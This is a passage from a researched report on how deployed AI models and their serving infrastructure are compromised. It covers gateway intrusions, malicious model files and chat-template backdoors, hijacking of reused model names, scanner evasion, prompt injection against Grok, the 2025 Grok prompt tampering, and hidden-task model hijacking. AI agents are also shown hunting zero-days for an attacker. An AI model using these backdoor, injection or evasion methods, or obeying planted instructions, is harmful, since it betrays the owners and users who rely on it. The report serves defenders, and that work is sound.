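They also used the stolen password to log in to the gateway's database and copy the model settings and virtual keys. LiteLLM issues virtual keys to individual teams so that nobody has to share the provider's own key. Finally, they added their own login key to a service account and marked some files as unchangeable to make them harder to remove. An owner who then only updated LiteLLM would have left the intruders with a way back in and a set of working keys.

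Microsoft's evidence shows that the intruders stole credentials and computing power, but not that they redirected requests or otherwise changed a model's answers. However, the settings they copied include the addresses to which LiteLLM sends requests.

The second system was RAGFlow, a program that finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to a language model. Here the intruders came closer to altering the application itself, by adding hidden code to its start-up files. Whenever a user entered the key for a model provider, the code sent the intruders a copy and suppressed its own errors so the user wouldn't notice. Replacing the stolen keys would not have helped for long, because the code would have captured the new ones. Microsoft could not tell which flaw the intruders had used.

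The third system ran Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers got in through a flaw in Kestra's login, CVE-2026-49869, and then created a workflow that ran their own commands. They read secrets from other programs on the same machine and installed a miner. As with Ray, anyone who gets past the login can run code without another flaw, because Kestra is designed to run tasks.

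### From a forum image to OpenAI's internal code

A code flaw in a minor system can become serious if a configuration error connects that system to an important one. Researchers at the security company Hacktron demonstrated this on OpenAI in July 2026. They started with an image upload on a public help forum and got as far as proposing a change in OpenAI's internal code (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). They stopped once they had shown that the attack worked.

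OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program. When a user uploads a picture in the HEIC format, which many phones use, Discourse passes it to an image tool that relies on the libheif library. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, a copy of Discourse and asked it to look for security problems in the installed libheif. It found that the package lacked some security fixes. libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the previous year, but the version packaged for Debian, the operating system in use, did not include the change. A specially made image could therefore make libheif write outside its reserved memory, the same kind of error as in llama.cpp. The researchers used this error to run code on the forum's server and become its administrators.

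Users log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts through single sign-on, a system that lets one account open several services. OpenAI had misconfigured it, so anyone who controlled the forum could also take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there, including OpenAI's employees. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and users can connect it to other services such as GitHub, Slack and email. The researchers used an employee's Codex account to open a pull request, a proposal to change code, in the main internal repository.

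The attack needed both flaws. The image flaw alone gave no access to ChatGPT accounts, and the sign-on error helped only someone who already controlled the forum. Fixing either one would therefore stop the attack. OpenAI fixed the sign-on error about 14 hours after the report, while Discourse was still working on a fix for the image flaw.

The researchers did not hijack a model. A pull request does not change the code until someone accepts it, so a real attacker would still have had to get past OpenAI's reviewers or find another route from the employees' accounts. The case still shows that a company's models depend on systems that few people would count as part of the serving stack. It also raises the question of authorisation again, because OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty for the sign-on error but said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum.

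### Discovery and patching

Hacktron's team began examining Discourse's image uploads on 23 July and controlled the forum two days later. Finding a missing fix in a large library used to require an expert to read the code closely, but AI models can now do much of that work. The team has since found the libheif library in software from Slack, Meta and GitHub, among others, so the same search may work against many other targets.

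Attackers also use AI agents to find such flaws. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports an attack on MONAI Label, a server on which research teams label medical scans and train imaging models. A human operator chose the targets and the goal and left the methods to AI agents. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, which accepted file names that led outside its storage folder and by default required no login. Within about 11 minutes, they could write files to the server. In a later session, they used the flaw to plant a file that ran automatically, which gave them full control of one university's machine.

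Amazon's security team was able to reconstruct the attack because the operator had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator has links to China, but has not established that a government was involved.

The speed of repair varies much more than the speed of discovery, as the cases in this table suggest.

| Flaw | Fix | First known use |
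|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM command flaw | Version 1.83.7 | Attack, 50 days after disclosure |
| MLflow request forgery | Version 3.15.0 | Attack, within hours of CVE assignment |
| libheif in Discourse | Ready two days after the report | Proof of concept, two days after the search began |
| MONAI Label file flaw | In the source code on 19 October 2026, but in no release by 21 November | Attack in September 2026, before the maintainers had a fix |
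| llama.cpp RPC server | Released two days before disclosure | None reported by 27 November 2026 |

The 50-day figure comes from CybelAngel, and the MLflow timing comes from SecurityWeek. Five cases are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has shown that AI caused the quick attacks on MLflow. Microsoft noticed that the LiteLLM intruders' programs had explanatory comments and careful error handling, both common in AI-written code, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote the programs.

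The number of known flaws is growing too. Researchers presented ten in llama.cpp alone at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *DEF CON 34*), and the three critical ones in its RPC server followed that autumn. A discovery helps defenders only if the maintainers release a fix and owners install it. MONAI Label's last release before its fix dated from 2024, and in November a hospital or university that wanted protection still had to block access to the server or switch on its login. Large companies can often respond within hours, but small open-source projects may have nobody responsible for fixing flaws.

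Owners can shorten the delay by installing every update immediately, but an update may itself be malicious. In October 2026 an attacker gained control of LiteLLM's code repositories with a key that its developers had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malicious version was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models those accounts could use.

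## Malicious model files and reused model names

Owners who installed the malicious LiteLLM update ran the attacker's code on their own machines. Loading a downloaded model can also run an attacker's code, because many model files contain instructions as well as weights.

### How loading a model runs code

Developers often save models with pickle, the Python tool behind the ShadowMQ flaws. A pickle file stores the steps for rebuilding the model's layers, settings and weights, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky steps into three kinds: importing a function or other object, calling it, and altering an existing object. A harmless file might import the function that creates an array and call it on the model's weights, but a malicious file can use the same kinds of steps to import the function that runs operating-system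 commands and give it a command. Python doesn't distinguish between the two, so the command runs before anyone uses the model.

heise online's *Hugging Face* notes that Hugging Face warns its users about this risk, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

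Other formats can carry code too. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers put a custom function inside a model as a "Lambda layer". TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model as a graph of operations. Ali and Case (2026) report in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that attackers can misuse legitimate TensorFlow operations to leak files or run commands. TensorFlow can't simply block those operations, because ordinary models need them.

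Some developers openly ask users to run code from their model repositories. A new kind of model may need functions that the loading software lacks, so its developer supplies them as Python files. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, is supposed to run such files only if the user switches on an option called trust_remote_code. The option records the user's consent but doesn't check whether the code is safe.

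In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a fake Llama model that relied on this option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that the model's configuration file pointed to a credential-stealing program that would have run before Transformers read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the program first stole and published the agent's own credentials. Hugging Face disabled the campaign's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

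### What safetensors leaves unprotected

The safetensors format stores only a model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. Loading a safetensors file copies the numbers into memory, and the file cannot call a function. An owner who accepts only safetensors files therefore avoids the danger of pickle.

The numbers in a model file can still be malicious. Suppose an attacker trains a fraud detector to approve any payment with a certain reference code and to judge all other payments normally. The attacker can save it as a safetensors file, and it will load without running any hidden code. The models that Salem, Backes and Zhang secretly trained to do a second task could also be saved in this format.

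A repository usually contains files besides the weights, and safetensors doesn't secure them. One is often a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the user's messages into the text the model reads. In GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, the template is inside the model file. A talk at a 2026 conference of OWASP, a software security foundation, described how an attacker can add a few lines to a template so that the model answers normally until a chosen phrase appears. The attacker doesn't need to change the model's weights.

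Attackers have many templates in which to hide instructions. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, nearly all with templates. According to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, the firm and Fujitsu researchers tested such backdoors on 18 models and four inference engines.

Criminals have begun to use altered templates. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes five GGUF models that users had downloaded 2,428 times. The models carried altered templates and a program for controlling Windows computers remotely. In the largest campaign, the attacker put the program after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read, so something else would have had to start it.

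### The flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library

In 2026 researchers at Pluto Security found a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model run an attacker's code even with trust_remote_code switched off. Many companies forbid their staff to switch on this option and consider other models safe to load, but the ban did not protect them against this flaw.

Transformers copied every field in `config.json`, the file that lists a model's settings, into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates the words in a text to one another. If this field contained the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers would download and run the code there without checking `trust_remote_code`. An attacker could therefore publish a model with harmless weights and a configuration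 file that pointed to malicious code elsewhere.

OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* limits the flaw to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, on machines that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto's range is probably right, because Pluto traced the fault to a change the developers made in August 2025.

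Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in roughly six months, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package. The smaller figure better indicates how many installations were exposed, but neither figure is a count of people, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Pluto argues that the exposed machines were unusually valuable because companies often install kernels on the GPU servers that run their models. Pluto doesn't describe any attack that used the flaw.

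Hugging Face released the fix in Transformers 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto's report. Transformers now ignores the dangerous field in a downloaded configuration file. It also requires trust_remote_code before it runs attention code from outside Hugging Face's own collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields, since a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers foresee every dangerous field.

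Users had little reason to upgrade quickly, because the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in passing, among other bug fixes, and the CVE did not appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Around that time, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 7.8, while Pluto had proposed 9.6.

Other safety options have failed in similar ways. In April 2025, the developers of PyTorch, another machine-learning framework, disclosed a flaw that let a model file run code even when the user had chosen to load only weights. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws of this kind in Diffusers, another Hugging Face library.

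A second flaw in Transformers is milder. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's code to the user's disk before asking for consent. Transformers didn't run the code if the user refused, but the file stayed on the disk, where a later load might use it. No patch existed when the center published its warning on 1 September.

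### How an attacker takes over a model's name

To replace a particular company's model, an attacker has to get the company to load a different file. Sometimes registering an abandoned name is enough. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "model namespace reuse".

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title. Unit 42 uses the fictional example of DentalAI/toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. Suppose a clinic's software fetches the latest version of this model whenever it starts. If DentalAI deletes its account, Hugging Face makes the name available again, and an attacker can register it and upload a different model as toothfAIry. The clinic's software will fetch the attacker's model the next time it starts. The attacker can do this without cracking a password or breaking Hugging Face's naming rules, even though the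 clinic agreed to use only DentalAI's model.

After a simple deletion, the clinic may notice a problem because its requests fail until the attacker registers the name. A change of ownership is harder to notice. If another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the clinic's software keeps working. If the buyer then deletes the old DentalAI account and an attacker registers the name, the attacker's model replaces the redirect without any interruption for the clinic.

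Unit 42 tested the method on two large cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers choose Hugging Face models from a catalogue and deploy them directly. A green tick marks the models that Google has verified as deployable. Some of these models were listed under author accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected to Unit 42's servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container that ran it, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

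The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model. Unit 42 describes this access as an initial way into a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the malicious code from both repositories after the demonstrations.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks customers from deploying those models. The scan may miss a name that an attacker registers within a day of its deletion, because the author will appear to exist again. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* says both Google and Microsoft took steps to address the issue, but neither Hackread nor Unit 42 describes a specific change by Microsoft.

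Fixing the two catalogues doesn't protect software that fetches models directly from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models by names an attacker could register. It also found models with such names on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, so users could receive a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face. A project can avoid the problem by requesting a fixed version of a model instead of the latest one under its name.

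Hugging Face had known about reused names since at least 2023, when the security start-up Legit Security reported a version of the problem and called it "AIJacking". The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* describes how an attacker could register a model's old name after its owner renamed it. Legit Security said hundreds of thousands of applications that relied on models from one author, "ai-forever", were at risk. Hugging Face replied that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models. Liav Caspi, Legit Security's co-founder, worried that Hugging Face would have to retire the rest by hand, and Unit 42's later results suggest that his concern was justified.

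The weakness is older than AI models. Garrett Calpouzos of the software security firm Sonatype told Hackread that namespace reuse is "repo-jacking by another name", referring to a known attack on code repositories. Some repositories put a placeholder under a deleted name so that nobody else can claim it.

An attacker could also try to alter models by breaking into the repository that hosts them. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

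### Scanning every model

An obvious defence is to scan each model before loading it. Most scanners read the file without running it and check its functions against a list. A scanner may flag only functions known to be dangerous, or any function not known to be safe. Neither rule works well for functions that have both legitimate and malicious uses. Qin and colleagues give the example of getattr, a Python function that looks up an attribute of an object. Attackers can use it, but many harmless models that recognise objects in pictures use it too.

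Hugging Face scans uploads with several tools and shows users the most severe result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the site labelled harmless Keras models with Lambda layers "Unsafe". The site also labelled two malicious files in Skops, a less common format, "Safe" because none of the scanners could read them. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found them all harmless.

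Two teams measured these errors more widely while testing their own scanners. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which traces what a pickle file would do without letting it act, then uses a language model to classify the result as malicious or harmless. They tested it on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which runs a model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. They used an existing set of 252 harmless files and 84 malicious ones. Most of those files were also in DITTO's test set.

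| Scanner | Malicious files missed, Qin and colleagues | Harmless files flagged, Qin and colleagues | Malicious files missed, Ali and Case | Harmless files flagged, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 11% | 6% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 6% | 6% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 98% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | 2% | 36% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
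| ModelShield | Not tested | Not tested | 44% | 0% |

The figures from Qin and colleagues leave out files that a scanner couldn't read. ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the files, and PickleScan's perfect record excludes seven malicious files that it couldn't open. The test probably overstates PickleScan's false alarm rate on ordinary models, because many of the harmless files were ones that Hugging Face's scanners had already failed to process or wrongly labelled unsafe. The teams probably ran Fickling differently, because their results for it are so far apart.

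ModelShield's 44% makes it look worse than it is, partly because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran but did only things it doesn't count as harmful, such as printing a message to show that an attack was possible. Others were broken or needed software that the test machine lacked. DITTO's result depends heavily on its language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and all 24 were obvious demonstrations. An attacker might also add text to a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

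False alarms are a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran the four older scanners on 10,000 public models and got 565 alarms. Only eight of those models were malicious, so a person checking the alarms would have dismissed about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. DITTO's false alarm rate is much lower, at 0.7%, but it would still produce about 70 false alarms in a collection of that size. A company that uses a few dozen models could check every alarm, but this would be difficult for a public repository with millions.

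Attackers can also test their files against public scanners before uploading them. Ali and Case collected 29 published ways to get past scanners, such as using an unlisted function that does the same job as a forbidden one, or compressing the file in a way the scanner can't unpack. ModelAudit, the best of the older tools, caught 19, and ModelScan caught nine. ModelShield caught all 29, because the methods didn't change what the malicious code did when it ran.

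ModelShield also found 41 malicious models among 105,000 that users had uploaded to Hugging Face in six weeks of spring 2026. Ali and Case classify two of them as real malware. One was presented as a language model that should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was 10 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it, and users had downloaded it 108 times in three days without any warning from Hugging Face's scanners. ModelShield may have missed other malicious models, because code that waits for a certain date or input can stay inactive while ModelShield monitors the model.

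These tools all scan for harmful code, but a model can be malicious without containing any. The fraud detector that approves payments carrying a secret reference code performs the same operations as a legitimate one. It doesn't open files or connect to outside servers, so even a perfect code scanner would pass it. If an attacker took over an abandoned name and uploaded a safetensors model that gave wrong diagnoses, the scanner would pass that too. To find such a fault, the clinic would have to compare the file with the original or test the model's answers, and ordinary tests can miss a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase.

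## What an intruder can change in a model, and what intruders have changed

An intruder with write access to the system running a deployed model can change the model's behaviour in several ways. Rewriting a line of the system prompt takes a minute and no knowledge of machine learning. Altering a few chosen weights takes far more skill but is harder for the owner to detect, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

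### Five ways to change a model's behaviour

The table starts with the changes that take the least effort. It describes typical systems, and a particular company's may differ.

| What the intruder changes | Access needed | When it takes effect | After a restart | After the owner installs a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or threshold | Write access to a setting | Usually at the next request | Remains if saved | Usually remains |
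| Input data | Write access to a data store, or a way to get an entry saved there | When the system next uses the entry | Remains | Remains |
| Output rules | Write access to the filter's settings or code | At the next answer, or when the filter restarts | Remains if saved | Usually remains |
| Whole weights file | Write access to the model registry or storage | When the server next loads the model | Remains | Disappears, unless the intruder also controls the source of the new file |
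| Selected weights | Ability to run code on the inference server, or write access to the file | At once in memory, or at the next load from the file | Disappears from memory, remains in the file | Disappears |

Many applications reload the system prompt for each request, so an edit reaches every user within seconds. In others, the prompt is part of the program's code, so an edit takes effect only with the next release. A routine update may overwrite the intruder's edit with the owner's saved copy, but if the intruder edited the saved copy, every update will reinstall the edit.

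Users rarely see these changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a paper on how users view system prompts, notes that several parties can modify a prompt at any time. Users may then mistake the effect of an instruction for a trait of the model.

Changing a threshold is just as easy. If an intruder raises the score at which a fraud detector blocks payments from 0.80 to 0.95, every payment scoring between those values goes through. Testing the model would not reveal the change, so the owner would have to notice that the software was blocking fewer payments.

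Input data can be even easier to change if the system reads material from the public. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, searched the social network X for relevant posts when it answered a question. The developer Simon Willison describes how Fabian Stelzer, who needed only an X account, posted an instruction next to a made-up word. When somebody used that word in a question, Grok replied with a haiku advertising an AI service.

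That was a prompt injection, and it affected only people who used the word. An attacker can also plant text that affects only chosen users. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. According to Willison, an attacker could therefore write text that made Grok replace one city's name with another's, but only for users in the United States. An owner who tested the system from another country would see correct answers. Rehberger reported the problem to xAI, which closed his reports as "Informational".

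Output rules apply while the model produces its answer or afterwards. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software around it picks a word. An intruder could add a rule that lowers the probability of certain names, so that the model tends to avoid them even though its prompt and weights are unchanged. Users might take this for caution. A filter that deletes whole answers is easier to notice because people complain when they get no reply.

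Replacing the whole weights file takes more preparation. The substitute has to do the model's normal work about as well as the original, or the owner will soon investigate. The simplest way to make one is to steal a copy of the original and train it further. The server keeps the old weights in memory until it next loads the model, so the replacement may have no effect for days. Restarting the server, which can remove some kinds of malicious software, would load the intruder's model.

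An intruder who wants to alter selected weights first has to work out which ones matter. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2024 when it made Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that the chatbot recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had to identify the parts of the model's network that represented the bridge before it could amplify their activity. It didn't change the stored weights, but an intruder who wanted to edit weights with the same precision would face the same search. If the intruder made the edit only in memory, for example through a flaw like the ones in llama.cpp, a restart would remove it along with most of the evidence.

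### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

The best-documented hijacking of a public chatbot used the easiest of these methods. Grok replies publicly when X users tag it in a post. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt behind these replies. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies.

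The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. Grok brought it up in reply to questions on other subjects, including one about a baseball player's salary (Platformer) and one about a picture of a dog (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025). When users objected, Grok apologized and then brought up South Africa again. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

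xAI's explanation came late the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had investigated the change and reversed it. xAI already required a code review for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had circumvented it. The company announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
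- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

xAI did not name the person responsible. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the company also did not explain how the person had gained such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first. The second remedy suggests that it was an employee.

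The company's account fits what independent experts suspected. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to quickly make a language model spread one person's ideology. He said that correcting even a single false claim in a model would take a lot of time, but that a change to the system prompt could force the result.

The exact wording of the change is still uncertain. Grok gave one researcher a supposed copy of the altered text, but chatbots often invent such things. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports speculation by Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, that a separate program searched the web and X, wrote a "Post Analysis" and passed it to Grok, and that someone had given the instructions to this program. Grok's replies mentioned such an analysis, but this is weak evidence for his theory. If he was right, the change reached Grok through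 its input data, and publishing the main system prompt would not reveal a similar change.

The edit may also have affected answers on other subjects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. xAI had not confirmed a connection at the time of its report. By 21 May Grok was again relying on mainstream academic sources.

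By xAI's account this was hijacking, because somebody changed a live model in breach of the company's rules. But only xAI says that nobody in authority approved the change, and it had an obvious reason to say so. Musk has promoted similar claims about South Africa, which led critics to suspect political direction from the top. None of the reports establishes who ordered the change.

### February and July 2025

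Three months earlier, in February, an xAI employee had added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin also said that code reviewers missed the change, according to eWeek. The person who made the May change avoided review altogether.

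The May change made Grok's replies so irrelevant that any reader could see something was wrong. The February instruction was much harder to notice because it only made Grok leave something out. X users found it because xAI let people read the system prompt, and the company removed it as soon as they pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as evidence that the system was working.

Removing the instruction did not restore the old answers. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer, and that in April tests it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment of output probabilities. Either could explain the change, but so could an ordinary model update or a change in the posts Grok retrieved. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more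 openness about such controls.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into Grok brought back old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI called the update faulty and did not describe it as unauthorised, so this was an accident, not a hijacking.

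The accident is still evidence of how much a few lines of a prompt can change a model's behavior. xAI tested parts of the instructions separately to find which had caused the replies. It blamed three, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led it to repeat the hateful views of people in the same thread.

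The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt was a sufficient explanation. He argued that a change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Willison replied that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, this showed that xAI had a looser approach to safety than its competitors. If so, the damage an intruder can do by editing a prompt depends partly on how well the model was trained to resist bad instructions.

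The July incident also exposed a weakness in the remedy xAI had announced in May, which was to publish its prompts. The public repository covers both xAI's chat assistant and its X bot, and PolitiFact reports that the company updated the published instructions over the weekend before the incident. Willison studied them and guessed which lines were to blame, but xAI then blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the repository. The company was updating the repository by hand, so the public copy was incomplete. Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

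An owner cleaning up after a real intruder could make the mistake xAI made in July. If the intruder's instructions remain in an old version of the code, a later update may bring them back.

### Hidden second tasks

Some machine-learning researchers use "model hijacking" in a narrower sense, for a less visible change in which the model keeps doing its normal job but also does a second job for the attacker. Salem and colleagues give the example of an ordinary image classifier that secretly recognises faces in pornographic films. In their view, attackers do this to avoid the cost of running a model and because the model's owner may get the blame for an illegal service.

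In their hardest test, Salem and colleagues started with a model that sorts pictures from a standard collection called CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The hidden task was to sort photographs of celebrities into eight groups according to whether the person was smiling, had an open mouth and wore heavy make-up. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker pairs each face group with one of the ten ordinary classes. One group might correspond to "airplane", for example.
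2. The attacker trains a separate network, the Camouflager, to disguise face photographs as ordinary pictures.
3. The attacker slips disguised photographs into the victim's training data, labelled with the paired classes.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker disguises a new photograph, submits it and translates the answer back. "Airplane" then means a particular kind of face.

The disguise has to fool a person without removing what the model needs. If *o* is an ordinary picture, *h* the face photograph, *c* the disguised result and *F* the features that a standard image network extracts, the Camouflager learns to minimise

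‖c − o‖ + ‖F(c) − F(h)‖ − ‖F(c) − F(o)‖

The first term makes the result look like the ordinary picture. The second keeps its features close to those of the face, and the third pushes them away from those of the ordinary picture. Adding the third term raised the hidden task's success rate from 65.7% to 73.7%. The model's accuracy on its normal task fell from 89.7% to 85.9%, but an owner who had never trained a clean version would have nothing to compare this with.

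But the attacker had to add 40,000 disguised photographs to a training set of 50,000 images, making up 44% of the total. With 20,000, or about 28%, success fell to 63.2%. For an easier hidden task, reading handwritten digits, success reached 99% with 10,000 added images, but those were still a sixth of the training data. Few companies would let one outsider supply so much, though a project that pools data from many strangers might. The disguised images also had visible flaws.

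The financial motive is weak too. Salem and colleagues cite hosting prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, so hijacking a model for a year would save an attacker at most about $21,000. An intruder with stolen cloud credentials could take the same computing power directly. Framing the owner, or hiding an illegal service behind a respectable one, is a stronger motive.

The method also can't handle a hidden task with more classes than the original. *CAMH* removes this limit with an extra layer that the attacker keeps private. Suppose the public model recognises ten digits and the attacker wants to identify 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker adds a prepared pattern of noise to a picture of a sign and submits the result. The model returns ten scores, one for each digit, and the private layer converts them into 43 scores, one for each kind of sign. The attacker trains the model, the noise and the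 layer together, but publishes only the model.

Across the tests, the hijacked models kept around 98% or more of their normal accuracy. On the hidden task, most reached over 85% of the accuracy of a model trained only for that task. The combination of digits and traffic signs was harder, but the figure still exceeded 60%. The extra layer probably matters less when both tasks have the same number of classes. In one such test, the figure was already 92.2% without the layer or the noise, and adding both raised it only to 94.7%.

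*CAMH* assumes that the attacker controls the whole training process, which an outsider who can only contribute data does not. A dishonest contractor or someone who uploads a model to a public site could have that control. An intruder with write access to a model registry could train a copy of the owner's model with a hidden task and then substitute it for the original. The attacker also needs the model's raw scores, because the private layer uses them as input. The attack therefore doesn't work if the service returns only its final answer, such as "seven".

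Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, describe a method that doesn't touch the training or change the model at all. The attacker collects one labelled example for each class of the new task, submits each example to the victim's model and records the scores. To classify a new picture, the attacker submits it and finds the example with the most similar scores:

label(x) = the label of the example xᵢ that minimises d(z(xᵢ), z(x))

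Here *z* stands for the model's scores and *d* is a distance measure. The number of classes has no limit, because the attacker can collect as many examples as needed.

One test used models that recognise emotions to identify 40 people in another set of photographs. The best models ranked the right person first over 60% of the time, according to the paper's main discussion, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A table in the same paper gives lower figures for the simplest network: 56% with access to its internal features and 32% with only its output scores. The 32% is the better guide to what an outside user could achieve. Results on other tasks varied widely. Scores from models trained to estimate age revealed a person's gender only 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

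Ghorbel and colleagues also found that the method can work on an untrained network with random weights. They suggest that even a random network tends to keep similar pictures close together and different ones apart. This finding weakens the case for the attack, because an attacker who has the pictures can run an untrained network on their own computer, or download a proper face-recognition model, and has little reason to use somebody else's.

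The method would be more useful to an intruder who can read a log of the model's scores but not the original photographs. The intruder might work out who had used the system by submitting pictures of known people and comparing the results with the log. This would breach privacy without changing the model's answers.

Ghorbel and colleagues also consider an owner who buys an emotion-recognition model and secretly uses it to track minorities. They argue that regulators can't judge a model's risk only by the task its developer trained it for. However, the owner has not hijacked the model, because the owner decides what it is for.

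In all three papers, the researchers tested the attacks on models they had trained or obtained themselves, and none of the papers describes a criminal using such an attack. They show that a model can do a second job without its owner noticing, but they give no evidence that this is common.

### What intruders have done

The next table lists cases in which someone gained unauthorised control of a working system. It excludes tests by security researchers, attacks on decoys and the July 2025 Grok accident.

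| Case | Way in | What the intruder got | Did the model's behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reported LLMjacking | Flaw in a web framework | Cloud credentials that gave access to hosted models | None reported |
| ShadowRay, both campaigns | Ray's open job interface | Computing power and passwords | None reported |
| LiteLLM gateway investigated by Microsoft | Exposed gateway | Keys, model settings and computing power | None reported |
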